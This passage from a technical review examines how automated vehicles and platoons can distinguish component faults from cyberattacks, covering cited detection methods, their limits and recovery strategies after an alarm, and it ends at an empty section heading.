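The method assumes that the sensors measure every part of the state. If they measured only the first quantity in the example, an attack of size 2, which produces the input (6, 4), and a fault of size 3, which produces (6, 15), would look the same in that measurement. Both push the first quantity by 6 units per second, and the two quantities do not affect each other in this model. Measuring the full state is hard for a car's steering because cars normally have no sensor for sideways speed.

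The metric also requires readings that an attacker has not altered. An attacker who controls both the readings and the commands could push the vehicle along (3, 2) while altering the readings so that the observer recovers (2, 5). The metric would then strongly indicate a fault. Roy and Dey assume that this does not happen.

The fault direction must also be correct. The two lines in the example are about 35 degrees apart, so an error of more than about 17 degrees towards the attack line changes the result from fault to attack. If the part actually failed along (1, 1) instead of (2, 5), the metric would classify the fault as an attack. The same could happen with a fault the engineers never listed.

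Roy and Dey also assume that a fault and an attack never occur together. If the inputs (3, 2) and (2, 5) occurred together, their sum would be (5, 7), which has a metric of +1.01. The method would report a fault and miss the attack. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) notes that researchers had not fully solved how to diagnose both at once.

In this small example, an engineer could instead solve

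η = Bα + Ef

for both unknowns, which correctly gives α = 1 and f = 1 for the input (5, 7). But with two quantities and two directions, every possible input splits into some amount of attack and some amount of fault. A gust of wind would then look like a combination of the two.

The original metric also classifies an anomaly as a fault or an attack when neither explanation fits. The input (2, −3) is 3.61 from the attack line and 2.97 from the fault line, so the metric is +0.63 and the input is classified as a fault. But the input is only 3.61 long, so the nearest fault explains very little of it. It would be safer to report "neither" when both distances are large compared with the input, since a hill or gust missing from the model could cause this kind of mistake.

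### Attacks that mimic faults

Even perfect measurements cannot distinguish a fault from an attack if the fault is in the actuator that an attacker would target. Suppose a steering motor turns the wheels 0.02 radians further than the controller commands. An attacker who adds 0.02 radians to the command before it reaches the motor has the same effect on the car. B and E then point in the same direction, so both distances and the metric are zero whatever the cause. Faults in steering motors, brakes and drive motors are among the most important to detect, and the car's motion alone cannot distinguish many of them from attacks.

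Roy and Dey discuss attacks designed to look like faults, but the condition they give is too broad. They state that an attack will be indistinguishable from a fault if there is a false command

α = B⁺Ef

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B. Such a command always exists, because the formula gives one for any fault. With their own matrices, it gives α = 1.23f. For a fault of size 1, the attack produces the input (3.69, 2.46), while the fault produces (2, 5). The metric for this attack is −2.51, a clear verdict of "attack".

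The formula finds the attack that comes closest to the fault, which may still be far away. A perfect imitation requires

Bα = Ef

so the fault's effect must lie within the directions that the attacker can produce. In the two-quantity example this is impossible for any fault other than zero, because the two lines meet only at the origin.

An attacker who controls more actuators can imitate a fault more easily. In the bicycle model, steering changes both sideways speed and yaw rate, while braking the left and right wheels unequally mainly changes yaw rate. Within the actuators' limits, an attacker who controls both steering and braking could produce any combination of these changes in the model, and so could copy the effect of any fault.

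If attacks could produce every possible input, the system would also label almost every real fault an attack. The distance to the nearest attack would always be zero, so the metric could never be positive. A real fault would score zero with a perfect estimate and slightly below zero with a noisy one. This bias matters because a manufacturer might widen the set of possible attacks to be cautious.

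How the input changes over time can provide some further evidence. The 2020 paper argues that faults follow physical laws, while an attacker can design a signal that does not. For example, a brake does not normally lose and regain half its force every two seconds, so that pattern would suggest interference. But an attacker can also copy the gradual decline of a worn brake, so a signal that looks like wear does not rule out an attack.

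### The same problem with sensors

Roy and Dey's method covers false commands, but many attacks falsify readings instead. For a sensor, the problem is usually worse. Suppose a radar reports a gap of 32 metres when the true gap is 30. A calibration error and a spoofed signal both add 2 metres to the same reading:

measured gap = true gap + 2

This radar reading can be wrong in only one direction, so a fault and an attack would both shift it the same way. A second radar might show that the first is wrong, but not whether a fault or an attack caused the error. A better filter or a larger network would not show this either, because it would receive the same numbers in both cases.

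If a fault and an attack produce exactly the same readings, a detector can only use how common each cause is to choose between them. If radars go out of calibration 99 times as often as attackers spoof them in this way, the error is 99% likely to be a fault, and examining the readings doesn't change that probability. Guessing that it is a fault may be reasonable, but the guess is based on reliability records and crime statistics rather than the car's motion, and it would be wrong whenever the cause was an attack.

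An attack on several sensors can look like an ordinary fault in one. In the earlier example with three speed sensors, an attacker who shifts two readings by the same amount makes the third, correct reading appear false. So although unrelated parts rarely fail together, checking for simultaneous errors in several sensors can miss an attack.

If more sensors gave correct readings, the detector could establish that two other readings were wrong by the same amount. This would be better evidence of an attack, but not conclusive, because a shared power supply, a shared mounting or a software bug could also cause the same error in both.

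### Tests that sort faults from attacks

*Fault Classification in Mixed Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicle Platoons* notes that few studies try to distinguish the faults that detectors find in platoons. In *Online fault classification in Connected Autonomous Vehicles using output-only measurements*, Khalil, Al Janaideh and Kundur (2023) offer one of the most direct tests on physical machines. Their method uses only the vehicles' speeds to sort anomalies into motor disturbances, false data injection and communication delays.

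The method estimates one vehicle's speed from the speeds of the vehicles ahead of and behind it. Each type of anomaly enters the platoon at a different point and changes the relationship between these speeds, so the method makes a separate estimate for each type. It then chooses the type whose estimate best matches the measured speed over a moving window.

The exact calculation depends on how the following vehicle reacts later, so it works only on recorded data. Khalil and colleagues therefore trained three neural networks to imitate it using current data. During training, the networks made the decisions until their output differed from that of the exact calculation. The program then recorded the correct answer and used it for further training.

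The researchers trained the networks on simulated platoons and tested them on three small wheeled robots travelling at up to 0.15 metres per second. Each of the 120 test runs lasted 50 seconds and contained one type of anomaly.

| Anomaly | How the researchers created it | Runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Motor disturbance | Noise in the command to one wheel | 37 of 40 |
| False data | Noise in the speed sent by radio | 40 of 40 |
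| Communication delay | Speed data arriving 1 to 3 seconds late | 38 of 40 |

Overall accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 85.8% for the best of the other classifiers tested. This is good evidence that a platoon's motion can show where a disturbance enters, even when the classifier was trained only on simulations.

But the test doesn't show that motion can reveal whether an anomaly was deliberate. The "attack" was noise in a radio message, and a broken speed sensor or transmitter in the vehicle ahead could produce the same noise. An attacker's tampering with the motor command would look like a motor disturbance. A late message could come from jamming or an overloaded network. The study groups all three anomalies as faults, which is a better fit for a method that identifies the affected component than for one that identifies an adversary.

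Timing is also a concern. Khalil and colleagues point out that a crash may follow a fault in less than a second, yet their moving window covers 10 seconds of data. The networks may classify some anomalies before the window fills, but the study does not report how quickly they can do so reliably.

Wu, Acharya and colleagues (2023) added human drivers in a related study, *Multi-Head Attention Machine Learning for Fault Classification*. They trained a neural network to recognise five conditions from the speeds of three vehicles: a weakened motor, false data, denial of service (here, speed data arriving late), a distracted driver and a drunk driver.

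On robots, the network correctly classified 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. With only 50 runs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. An LSTM-based network reached 78% accuracy.

The errors came mainly from the false-data and denial-of-service runs, which produced very similar speeds. The LSTM-based network classified all ten denial-of-service runs as false data. Confusing the two might not change the response much, because both are attacks on the same radio link. But these errors show that accuracy can fall when two causes have similar effects, and a well-designed attack could resemble a fault even more closely than these two attacks resemble each other.

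The label "attack" can also depend on the shape of the error rather than on who caused it. Slama, Alaya and Zidi (2022), in *Towards Misbehavior Intelligent Detection Using Guided Machine Learning in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks*, classified simulated radio messages as normal, faulty or malicious. Their best classifier, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.931 on these three classes. Its score rose only slightly, to 0.940, when they combined faults and attacks into one class.

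This is weaker evidence than it first appears that faults are easy to separate from attacks, because of how Slama and colleagues label the messages. They label delayed messages and messages with a constant or random error in position or speed as faults, and replayed messages, floods of messages and false identities as attacks. The classifier therefore learned to tell a constant offset from a replay, for example. An attacker who adds a constant offset to a position would produce data that they label as a fault. Slama and colleagues even call the sender of such an offset "the attacker" elsewhere in the paper.

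Slama and colleagues used the *VeReMi Extension* dataset, which describes all these types of misbehaviour as attacks and simulates traffic in about 1.6 square kilometres of Luxembourg City. They also gave the classifier each vehicle's map position, after finding that it helped separate normal vehicles from misbehaving ones. Given this information, a classifier could partly learn where the misbehaviour took place in the simulation, which would not help on other roads.

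None of these three studies tests a fault and an attack that put the same error into the same signal. In such a test, a classifier would receive identical data for both and must therefore give identical answers. With equal numbers of faults and attacks, it would be right half the time, however accurate it was in other tests.

Some researchers have therefore looked beyond physical measurements. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add software records to measurements from power systems in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*. For connected vehicles, Rathore, Jasti and Griffith (2023) warn in *Distinguishing Sensor Faults and Attacks in Connected Vehicle Networks Using Two-Step Verification* that a poor reputation score can result from a fault or an attack. They have a roadside unit give suspect vehicles an additional test.

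## What other evidence separates attacks from faults?

An attack and a fault can produce the same error in the same signal, so engineers need other evidence to identify the cause. They can check how long the error lasts, where the data became false on its way to the controller, what else went wrong at the same time, and what traces remain in the network and software. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers and engineers who work with industrial control systems (ICS), such as those in steel and water plants, and found that 18 had no way to tell attacks from faults.

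### How strong a clue has to be

A clue points to an attack if attacks produce it more often than faults do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of attack after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue in an attack / chance of the clue in a fault)

If faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, and a clue is 50 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, then a fault is still 20 times as likely as an attack after the clue is seen. A second clue of the same strength would make an attack more likely than a fault, but only if the two clues are independent. Two measures of how long an error lasted are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

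The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds:

| Faults per attack | After one clue | After two independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 1 for a fault | 25 to 1 for an attack |
| 1,000 | 20 to 1 for a fault | 2.5 to 1 for an attack |
| 10,000 | 200 to 1 for a fault | 4 to 1 for a fault |

Nobody knows which row applies to a road vehicle. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) cites more than 126 reported cyber incidents against autonomous vehicles, but calculating a rate would also require the number of vehicles and the hours they drove. The count also leaves out every attack that people mistook for a fault.

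Past counts of attacks are also a poor guide to how often they will happen in future. Parts wear out at a fairly steady rate, which a manufacturer can estimate from tests and warranty claims. But the rate of attacks can jump overnight if somebody publishes a working method, because every car with the same software becomes a target.

The strength of the clue is also uncertain. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out that an attacker, unlike a fault, generally also tries to go unnoticed, and that models of attacks are typically less certain than models of faults. An attacker who learns that a detector relies on a clue may stop producing it, and the factor of 50 would then no longer apply.

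### How long the error lasts

Many faults are brief. A satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, or a wheel slips on snow and its sensor reads too high for a second. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) therefore allow sensor i to be wrong by more than a limit εᵢ in at most eᵢ of any wᵢ consecutive readings.

The detector doesn't know the true value, so it compares sensors that measure the same quantity. If two readings satisfy

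|yᵢ − yⱼ| > εᵢ + εⱼ

then at least one of them is outside its limit. If this happens more than eᵢ + eⱼ times within the shorter of the two windows, at least one sensor has used up its allowance, and the detector raises an alarm.

The researchers set the allowances for a wheeled robot from four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow. The robot measured its speed ten times a second with a satellite receiver and a sensor on each side's wheels. In a window of 50 readings, the receiver was allowed 9 with errors above 0.19 metres per second, and the left wheel sensor was allowed 11 with errors above 0.195. The limits and allowances are added when the two sensors are compared. The alarm therefore sounds the twenty-first time in five seconds that their readings differ by more than 0.385 metres per second.

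They then added false values to one sensor's data from 17 further runs:

| Window | False alarm rate | Constant error of 0.8 m/s | Random error of 0 to 0.8 m/s | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last three columns give the share of tests that raised an alarm. Longer windows help the detector ignore brief faults, although the runs total only about 14 minutes of driving. The constant error was also easy to detect because the training drives were at 1 metre per second. The stealthy attack used values that made the robot's speed as uncertain as possible without standing out from the other sensors' readings.

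But the test separates brief errors from lasting ones, and faults can also last. Park and colleagues define a sensor as attacked if it ever exceeds its allowance, so a permanently damaged sensor counts as attacked. If 1 fault in 100 lasts long enough to trigger the alarm and every attack does, an alarm lowers the odds that the cause is a fault from 1,000:1 to 10:1. That is useful evidence, but faults would still cause most alarms.

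A brief attack can also be mistaken for a brief fault. If the wheel sensors are working perfectly, an attacker could falsify 20 of every 50 satellite speed readings by any amount without triggering an alarm. Those 20 readings span two seconds of every five, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in two seconds.

In a follow-up, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) deal with such attacks without trying to identify them. They combine current and past readings into a range that must contain the true speed if the allowances are correct. With a window of 50 and one bad sensor at a time, the range averaged 0.40 or 0.54 metres per second wide, depending on how much random motion they assumed. In simulations with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, some versions of the alarm caught the stealthy attack,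 probably because each false sensor had to agree with more other sensors.

The right allowance depends on conditions, since wheels slip more on snow than on dry asphalt. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to machines with several operating modes. A car using this version would not need one loose allowance for all conditions, but an attacker who could make it select its "snow" setting would have more room for false readings.

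### Comparing both ends of a link

A broken sensor sends a false reading, and the controller receives that same reading. If an attacker changes a good reading in transit, the controller receives a different value from the one the sensor sent. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* uses this difference to separate component faults from data falsified in transit.

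The method runs a filter at each end. The controller sends the command u, but the machine receives u*, which may be false. The machine's sensors send the reading y, but the controller receives y*. Leaving out a correction term, the two filters are

machine side: ż₁ = F z₁ + T u* + K y
controller side: ż₂ = F z₂ + T u + K y*

where z₁ and z₂ are the filters' estimates and the designer chooses the matrices F, T and K. The difference between the estimates, e = z₁ − z₂, follows

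ė = F e + T(u* − u) + K(y − y*)

A component fault changes y and, if nobody tampers with the link, changes y* by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference. Suppose each filter tracks a single number, with F = −1 and K = 1. If a speed sensor sends a value 3 metres per second too high, the difference stays at zero. If the sensor sends the correct speed and an attacker adds 3 metres per second during transmission, the difference settles at −3.

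A machine-side filter also exposes an attack that a controller-side detector cannot detect. An attacker can send a false command and subtract its effects from the readings returned to the controller, so that they look normal. The machine-side filter still receives both the false command and the true readings.

The filters must exchange their estimates, and an attacker may alter that exchange too. The method therefore assumes the attacker cannot reach every channel between the filters, and uses only combinations of the estimates that the attacker cannot change. Unknown input observers on the machine side then produce four separate alarm signals for attacks on commands, attacks on readings, actuator faults and sensor faults.

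In 100 simulated runs, with the attacker controlling two of four channels, the method detected 95–96% of attacks on commands and 90–99% of attacks on readings. It detected 92–93% of actuator faults and 96% of sensor faults. These figures include runs in which several of these types of attack and fault occurred together, a case that the geometric metric of Roy and Dey cannot handle. In a separate comparison, an earlier method that varies the commands over time reported an attack when there was only an actuator fault.

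However, the study simulated a general linear system with four state variables, not a vehicle, and gives no false positive rates. It leaves imperfect networks for later work. Even a short message delay would create a difference between the two ends of the network, because a car braking at 5 metres per second squared changes speed by 0.1 metres per second in 20 milliseconds.

The assumption that attackers target only the communication channels is more restrictive. If someone fires a laser at a LiDAR or sends false satellite signals, the reading is already false when it enters the link. The values at both ends match, so the method would report a sensor fault. Conversely, a defective gateway that garbled values in transit would look like an attack. The method can find where the data became false, but this is good evidence about the cause only when faults and attacks tend to occur in different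 places.

### Errors that appear together

Unrelated parts rarely fail at the same time. If a camera and a LiDAR each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, so a double failure almost certainly has a shared cause.

The shared cause of a double failure need not be an attack. If fog thick enough to disturb both sensors occurs once in 1,000 hours, it causes double failures 100,000 times as often as coincidence does. An investigator therefore has to compare an attack with other shared causes rather than with coincidence.

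Errors shared by many cars can help locate the cause, but they don't always show whether it was a fault or an attack. If thousands of cars develop the same braking error on the morning after a software update, the update is the likely cause, but the error could come from a programming mistake or an attack on the manufacturer's server. If every car passing one junction suddenly gets a false position, someone may be transmitting false satellite signals nearby. Tall buildings that reflect the signals could also cause the error, but they would do so every day.

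Ahmed and colleagues suggest also looking at the direction of cause and effect. When a motorised valve fails, the reading from the flow sensor behind it changes, but a failed flow sensor doesn't affect the valve. In their view, an attacker who wants to falsify the flow convincingly has to falsify the valve's data too. A car's brakes and speed sensors have a similar relationship. False data from both, with no physical failure linking them, would be better evidence of an attack than an error in either alone.

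They also propose a decoy sensor that exists only in software. It has no hardware to break, so they argue that any manipulation of it must come from an attack. However, a software bug could also corrupt it, and it can reveal an attack only if the attacker tampers with it.

In one of the earliest statistical attempts to separate the two causes, Basile, Gupta and colleagues (2006) applied hidden Markov models to networks of small environmental sensors in *An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks*. Such a model assumes that the environment moves with fixed probabilities between states nobody observes directly, such as "cold night" and "warm day", and that each state makes certain readings more likely. Their method learns how the environment normally changes and how the corrupted data change, then uses the structure of these models to determine the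 type of error or attack. For example, a stuck sensor would give the same reading in every state, whereas an attacker could make the data show a warm day that never happened.

They demonstrated the method on a month of real data from sensors on Great Duck Island. A car has fewer sensors that measure the same thing, and its surroundings change much faster than an island's weather. Park and colleagues also object that the method makes specific assumptions about the form or direction of faults and attacks, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

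### Traces in the network and software

Network and software records can show what happened to a value after the sensor measured it. Ahsan and colleagues compare the value of each power grid measurement in three places: the field, the network message and the receiving program's log. The table applies their idea to a car whose true gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres.

| Sensor's own record | Message on the network | Controller's log | What it suggests |
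|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 32 m | 32 m | Sensor fault, or false signals aimed at the sensor |
| 30 m | 32 m | 32 m | Change in transit |
| 30 m | 30 m | 32 m | Change inside the program, from tampering or a bug |

In one case study, the field measurement was about 1.16 million, while the message and the log both contained about 1.43 million, a mismatch that correctly indicated false data injection. In another, the measurement, message and log all contained the same value, far outside the normal range, which correctly indicated a fault. In a car, such agreement would be weaker evidence of a fault, because attackers can spoof radar, LiDAR and satellite receivers from outside the vehicle.

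An attacker can also create the evidence used to tell attacks from faults. In the fifth case study, failed equipment was sending a value of about 1.97 million. The attacker changed the value in the message to about 1.90 million, and the mismatch led to a diagnosis of false data injection. This diagnosis correctly identified the attack but missed the equipment failure. The study consists of five such cases and gives no error rates.

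Message timing can help separate attacks from faults even when nobody has the sensor's own record. If extra copies of a radar message appear between the regular ones, likely explanations are a second sender or a bug that makes a control unit send too often. A miscalibrated radar would not add messages. Missing messages are harder to interpret, because a healthy unit that an attacker has forced off the CAN bus looks like a broken one.

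Manufacturers can also add the sender authentication that the original CAN standard lacks. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. With a 24-bit code, a random forgery has about a 1 in 17 million chance of passing. A failed check is strong evidence that the message did not come from a unit with the right key and counter.

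However, a healthy unit can fail the check if its counter is out of step after a restart, or if a garage installed it without the right key. If 90% of forgery attacks cause failed checks and only 1 in 1,000 faults does, a failed check is 900 times as likely in a forgery attack as in a fault. It would then turn odds of 1,000 to 1 for a fault into nearly even odds. A passed check doesn't rule out an attack, because a spoofed radar or a control unit that an attacker has taken over still sends false readings with a valid code.

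Software integrity checks have similar limits. The car calculates a fingerprint of each installed program and compares it with a value from the manufacturer. Tampering can cause a mismatch, but so can a damaged memory chip or an interrupted update. Because a match shows only that the stored program is intact, the check could miss attacks that overwrite values in memory while a program runs, a type Ahsan and colleagues include.

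Finding the cause of a failure from vehicle records is difficult even without an attacker. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system of language-model agents to investigate software failures in Volvo's driverless haul trucks. They note that the time on an incident report can be several minutes late, while the analysis needs it to be accurate to within seconds, and that the reporter's theory can mislead the investigation.

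In 10 of 12 past incidents with known fixes, the agents placed the faulty file among their three best hypotheses. Two human experts judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in 9 incidents, the other in only 4. If experts disagree this much about ordinary software faults when they know the fix, a car is unlikely to be able to use its logs to distinguish an attack from a fault reliably within seconds, especially if an attacker may have altered them.

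### Classifiers that learn to name the cause

A classifier could learn from examples labelled "fault" and "attack" how to weigh all these clues. But Ahsan and colleagues point out that failures are infrequent and that the data are usually unbalanced between the different faults and attacks, which severely affects classifiers. Researchers therefore often create the examples themselves, and the classifier may learn to recognise patterns produced by their method.

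Suppose a simulator produces faults by adding random noise to a radar reading and attacks by adding exactly 2 metres. A classifier can score perfectly in the simulator by learning that a steady error means an attack. On the road, it would classify every misaligned radar's steady error as an attack. A more complex network would not help, because the same wrong rule fits all the simulator's examples.

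Balanced test data also make an "attack" verdict look more reliable than it would be in use, if attacks are rarer than faults. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of faults and 95% of attacks. It is then 19 times as likely to give an "attack" verdict in an attack as in a fault. But if faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, the odds are about 53 to 1 that an "attack" verdict is wrong.

A fair test set would contain matched pairs, in which a fault and an attack put the same error into the same signal for the same length of time. Any accuracy above chance on these pairs would come from the other evidence. Each example would need the sensor's own record, the network messages with their timing and authentication results, and the software logs. The set should include lasting faults, brief attacks, fog, faulty updates, and faults and attacks that occur together.

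The faults should come from real broken parts where possible. The attacks should come from people who know how the classifier works and try to make an attack look like a fault, or hide a fault behind an attack. The test vehicles should be different from those in the training data. Ahsan and colleagues plan to develop a larger benchmark with an industry partner, but for power systems.

Such a test would have to be large. If faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, a classifier that mistakes 1 fault in 1,000 for an attack will produce about as many false attack reports as correct ones. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below that level, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent faults without it calling any of them an attack.

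## What should a vehicle do when the cause of an alarm is unknown?

A car with a failed radar can stop using it until a garage replaces it. Replacing the radar will not help if someone is spoofing it, and the attacker may switch to the camera or the radio link once the car ignores the radar. The attacker may also want to set off the alarm. *Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles* notes that a vehicle might stop its engine when it detects anomalous sensors, so anyone who can trigger the detector might be able to stop the vehicle. For a similar reason, Li, Wang and Zhang object in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* to software that crashes a program whenever it detects a violation.

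The car may have only seconds to act, while finding the cause can take days, so it needs a response that is reasonable for both a fault and an attack. At first, knowing which signals are wrong is more useful than knowing why. The cause matters more later, when someone has to decide whether the car can safely use the sensor again and whether other cars are at risk.

Researchers have studied recovery after an alarm much less than detection. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023 in the conferences and journals they searched. They define recovery as bringing a machine back to a chosen physical state, such as parked on the hard shoulder. In "shallow" recovery, the usual controller continues with corrected inputs, while in "deep" recovery a separate controller takes over.

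| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reading with the model's prediction | A recent state that the car can trust | The error grows within seconds |
| Rely on the sensors that still agree | Enough correct sensors | An attacker may have falsified the ones that agree |
| Widen the following gap | Time and road space | Slowing down affects the cars behind |
| Hand over to a driver or stop | A ready driver or a safe place | The attacker may want the car to stop |

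### How long a prediction lasts

A car that ignores its position sensor can estimate its position from its last trusted position, speed and heading. At 20 metres per second, a heading error of 1 degree moves the estimate sideways by 20 × sin(1°), or about 0.35 metres, every second. A constant error in the yaw-rate sensor makes the heading increasingly wrong, so the sideways position error builds more slowly at first but grows with the square of time.

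| Time without a position reading | Sideways error from a heading 1° off | Sideways error from a yaw rate 0.1° per second off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.35 m | 0.02 m |
| 3 s | 1.05 m | 0.16 m |
| 5 s | 1.75 m | 0.44 m |
| 10 s | 3.5 m | 1.75 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. With the 1-degree error, it could leave the lane in about 2.4 seconds. Prediction alone can therefore cover a brief dropout or the start of a stop, but not the rest of the journey.

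The gap to the car ahead has the same problem. In *TRACER*, a method for restoring adaptive cruise control after an attack, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even an accurate reconstruction of a car's speed does not guarantee the right gap. The gap depends on the accumulated difference between the two cars' speeds, so a steady error of 0.2 metres per second makes it wrong by 2 metres after ten seconds. They therefore train a neural network to imitate normal car-following, both speed and gap, from corrupted data. In six attack scenarios, it was more accurate, more stable and safer than earlier recovery methods.

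TRACER starts its recovery when the car-following model's response to the measured state falls outside the range seen in attack-free driving. In the Intelligent Driver Model, one extra metre of gap changes the acceleration by

2a(s*)² / s³

where a is the maximum acceleration, s the gap and s* the target gap. With the earlier settings, a car at 20 metres per second and a gap of 23.5 metres has a value of 0.075. If an attacker adds 20 metres to the measured gap, the value falls to 0.012, which could trigger recovery. But if the leader changes lanes and the next car really is 43.5 metres ahead at the same speed, the value is also 0.012. This trigger has the advantage of a physical meaning, but it cannot separate a false state from an unusual true one.

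### Reaching the hard shoulder in time

Zhang, Burbano and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a controller that takes over after an alarm and tries to reach a safe state within a set time. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a stored state from before the attack could have begun. The store must reach back further than the longest detection delay.
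2. It uses the commands sent since then to estimate the current state and its uncertainty.
3. It calculates the commands most likely to bring the vehicle into the target area.
4. It applies only the first command, updates the estimate and repeats the calculation.

The controller was tested on a car in a driving simulator and on a small robotic car. In both tests, false sensor data steered the vehicle towards the opposite lane, and the alarm came 1.5 seconds after the attack began. The vehicle then had to reach the shoulder. The table gives the share of successful runs.

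| Recovery method | Simulated car | Robotic car |
|---|---|---|
| Usual controller with predicted readings | 20% | 0% |
| Earlier recovery controller | 0% | 0% |
| New controller, no sensors | 100% | 80% |
| New controller with the sensors not under attack | 100% | 100% |

The robotic car stopped in the middle of the lane when it used only predicted readings, because its estimated position was on the shoulder. The new controller took about 30 steps on this car, or 3 seconds at ten commands a second, and calculated each command in less than 9 milliseconds on average.

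These results are good evidence that the choice of controller matters, but weaker evidence of how often recovery would work on a road. The success rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests a small number of runs. Success also depended on the vehicle's final sideways position, not on whether it could find a gap in traffic on the way. If the road has no shoulder, the car needs a different target.

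To use this method, the vehicle doesn't have to determine whether a fault or an attack corrupted the sensor data, but it does have to check that the actuators are working, because the method assumes that the steering and motor carry out its commands. If the steering motor is failing, the recovery controller could make the situation worse.

The improvement from using the remaining sensors also shows why isolation is useful. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) reports that earlier recovery methods based on a vehicle model can handle an attack on one sensor but not on several. It proposes identifying which sensors are under attack before choosing how to recover.

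### Limiting the damage before finding the culprit

A platoon can reduce the influence of a suspect reading without rejecting it. *Distributed control under compromised measurements* (He, Hashemi and Johansson, 2020) presents an observer that sorts the cars' position and speed sensors into three groups: definitely under attack, definitely sound, and suspect. It ignores readings from the attacked sensors, accepts those from the sound ones, and limits how far each suspect sensor's residual can move the estimate.

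Suppose a car in the middle of a five-car platoon has five versions of its position, one from its own receiver and four calculated from its neighbours' data. One version is wrong by 50 metres. The observer adds up the five residuals and moves the estimate by a quarter of the total. Leaving noise aside, the estimate would settle 10 metres from the truth. Capping each residual at 2 metres would reduce that error to half a metre. A genuine change would appear in all five versions, so the cap would delay the car's response without blocking it.

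He and colleagues simulated five cars 100 times with random false data in the third car's sensor. The estimation errors quickly became small, and the cars settled at the intended speed of 10 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres. The method can tolerate false data from two of the five position sensors, but not three. It also assumes that the radar or camera measuring the distance to the next car can be trusted, and that each car is given the largest possible noise and the largest number of sensors that could give false data.

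The simulated driving was unrealistic because the controller was set to command an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared for each metre of gap error, about five times what ordinary tyres can deliver, and the vehicle model did not limit acceleration. The test therefore supports the observer more than the complete platoon controller.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* presents a design that limits how much radio messages can affect a car's acceleration. The design guarantees that the cars do not collide even if an attack on the messages is never detected, provided that the on-board sensors are sound. After an alarm, a follower ignores the messages and uses only its own sensors. The platoon can then move the compromised car to the rear, where no other car relies on its messages. The researchers tested this on four small robotic cars. The same response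 would suit a broken transmitter, because the follower loses the same information in both cases.

If the leader of a platoon loses communication, another car can take its place. *Vehicular Resilient Control Strategy for a Platoon of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) simulates this for four vehicles after a denial-of-service attack on the leader. It uses a communication delay of 15 seconds as the limit for bringing the old leader back into the platoon. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in that time, so the other cars must be able to drive safely without the old leader's messages.

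A follower may also widen its gap when it loses radio data. With a standstill distance of 2 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, increasing the time gap from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increases the distance from 12 to 32 metres. If the follower drives 2 metres per second slower than its leader, it needs ten seconds to open this gap. Widening the gap is therefore a good precaution against later errors, but it is too slow for an emergency already under way.

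### The cost of responding wrongly

Discarding a true report of hard braking can cause a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 12 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower's detector rejects the report as false, so the follower keeps a constant speed for one second before braking equally hard. It hits the leader one second after it starts braking, at a relative speed of 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour.

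If the follower had braked at 3 metres per second squared during the first second, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the leader. If the report had been false, the follower would have slowed by only 3 metres per second while it checked its radar. Partial braking is therefore a sensible response to an unconfirmed report at this distance. Full braking for every such report would endanger the cars behind, and an attacker could trigger it repeatedly.

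The same problem affects systems that block suspicious messages. *CAHOOT* (Micale, Costantino and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systems that only raise an alert from those that also try to prevent an intrusion. A false alarm is a nuisance in an alert-only system, but it could cause a system that also tries to prevent intrusions to block a driver's genuine braking command.

A car should require less evidence for an alarm when it is closer to danger. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, estimate a deadline for detection and adjust a CUSUM detector to meet it. In the earlier speed example, an offset that held the residual at 0.8 raised the alarm at the eleventh reading. Lowering the allowance from 0.5 to 0.45 would raise it at the ninth. At 20 metres per second and ten readings a second, the car would travel 4 metres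 less before the alarm, but there would be more false alarms. That may be acceptable when the car is just behind another, but not on an empty road.

A recovery system should also be safe when the alarm is false. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues tested theirs under this condition. The drone always returned to its intended height, and the simulated linear systems reached their targets 97% of the time. They do not report this test for either car, although stopping on the shoulder unnecessarily also carries a risk.

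### What the rules ask for

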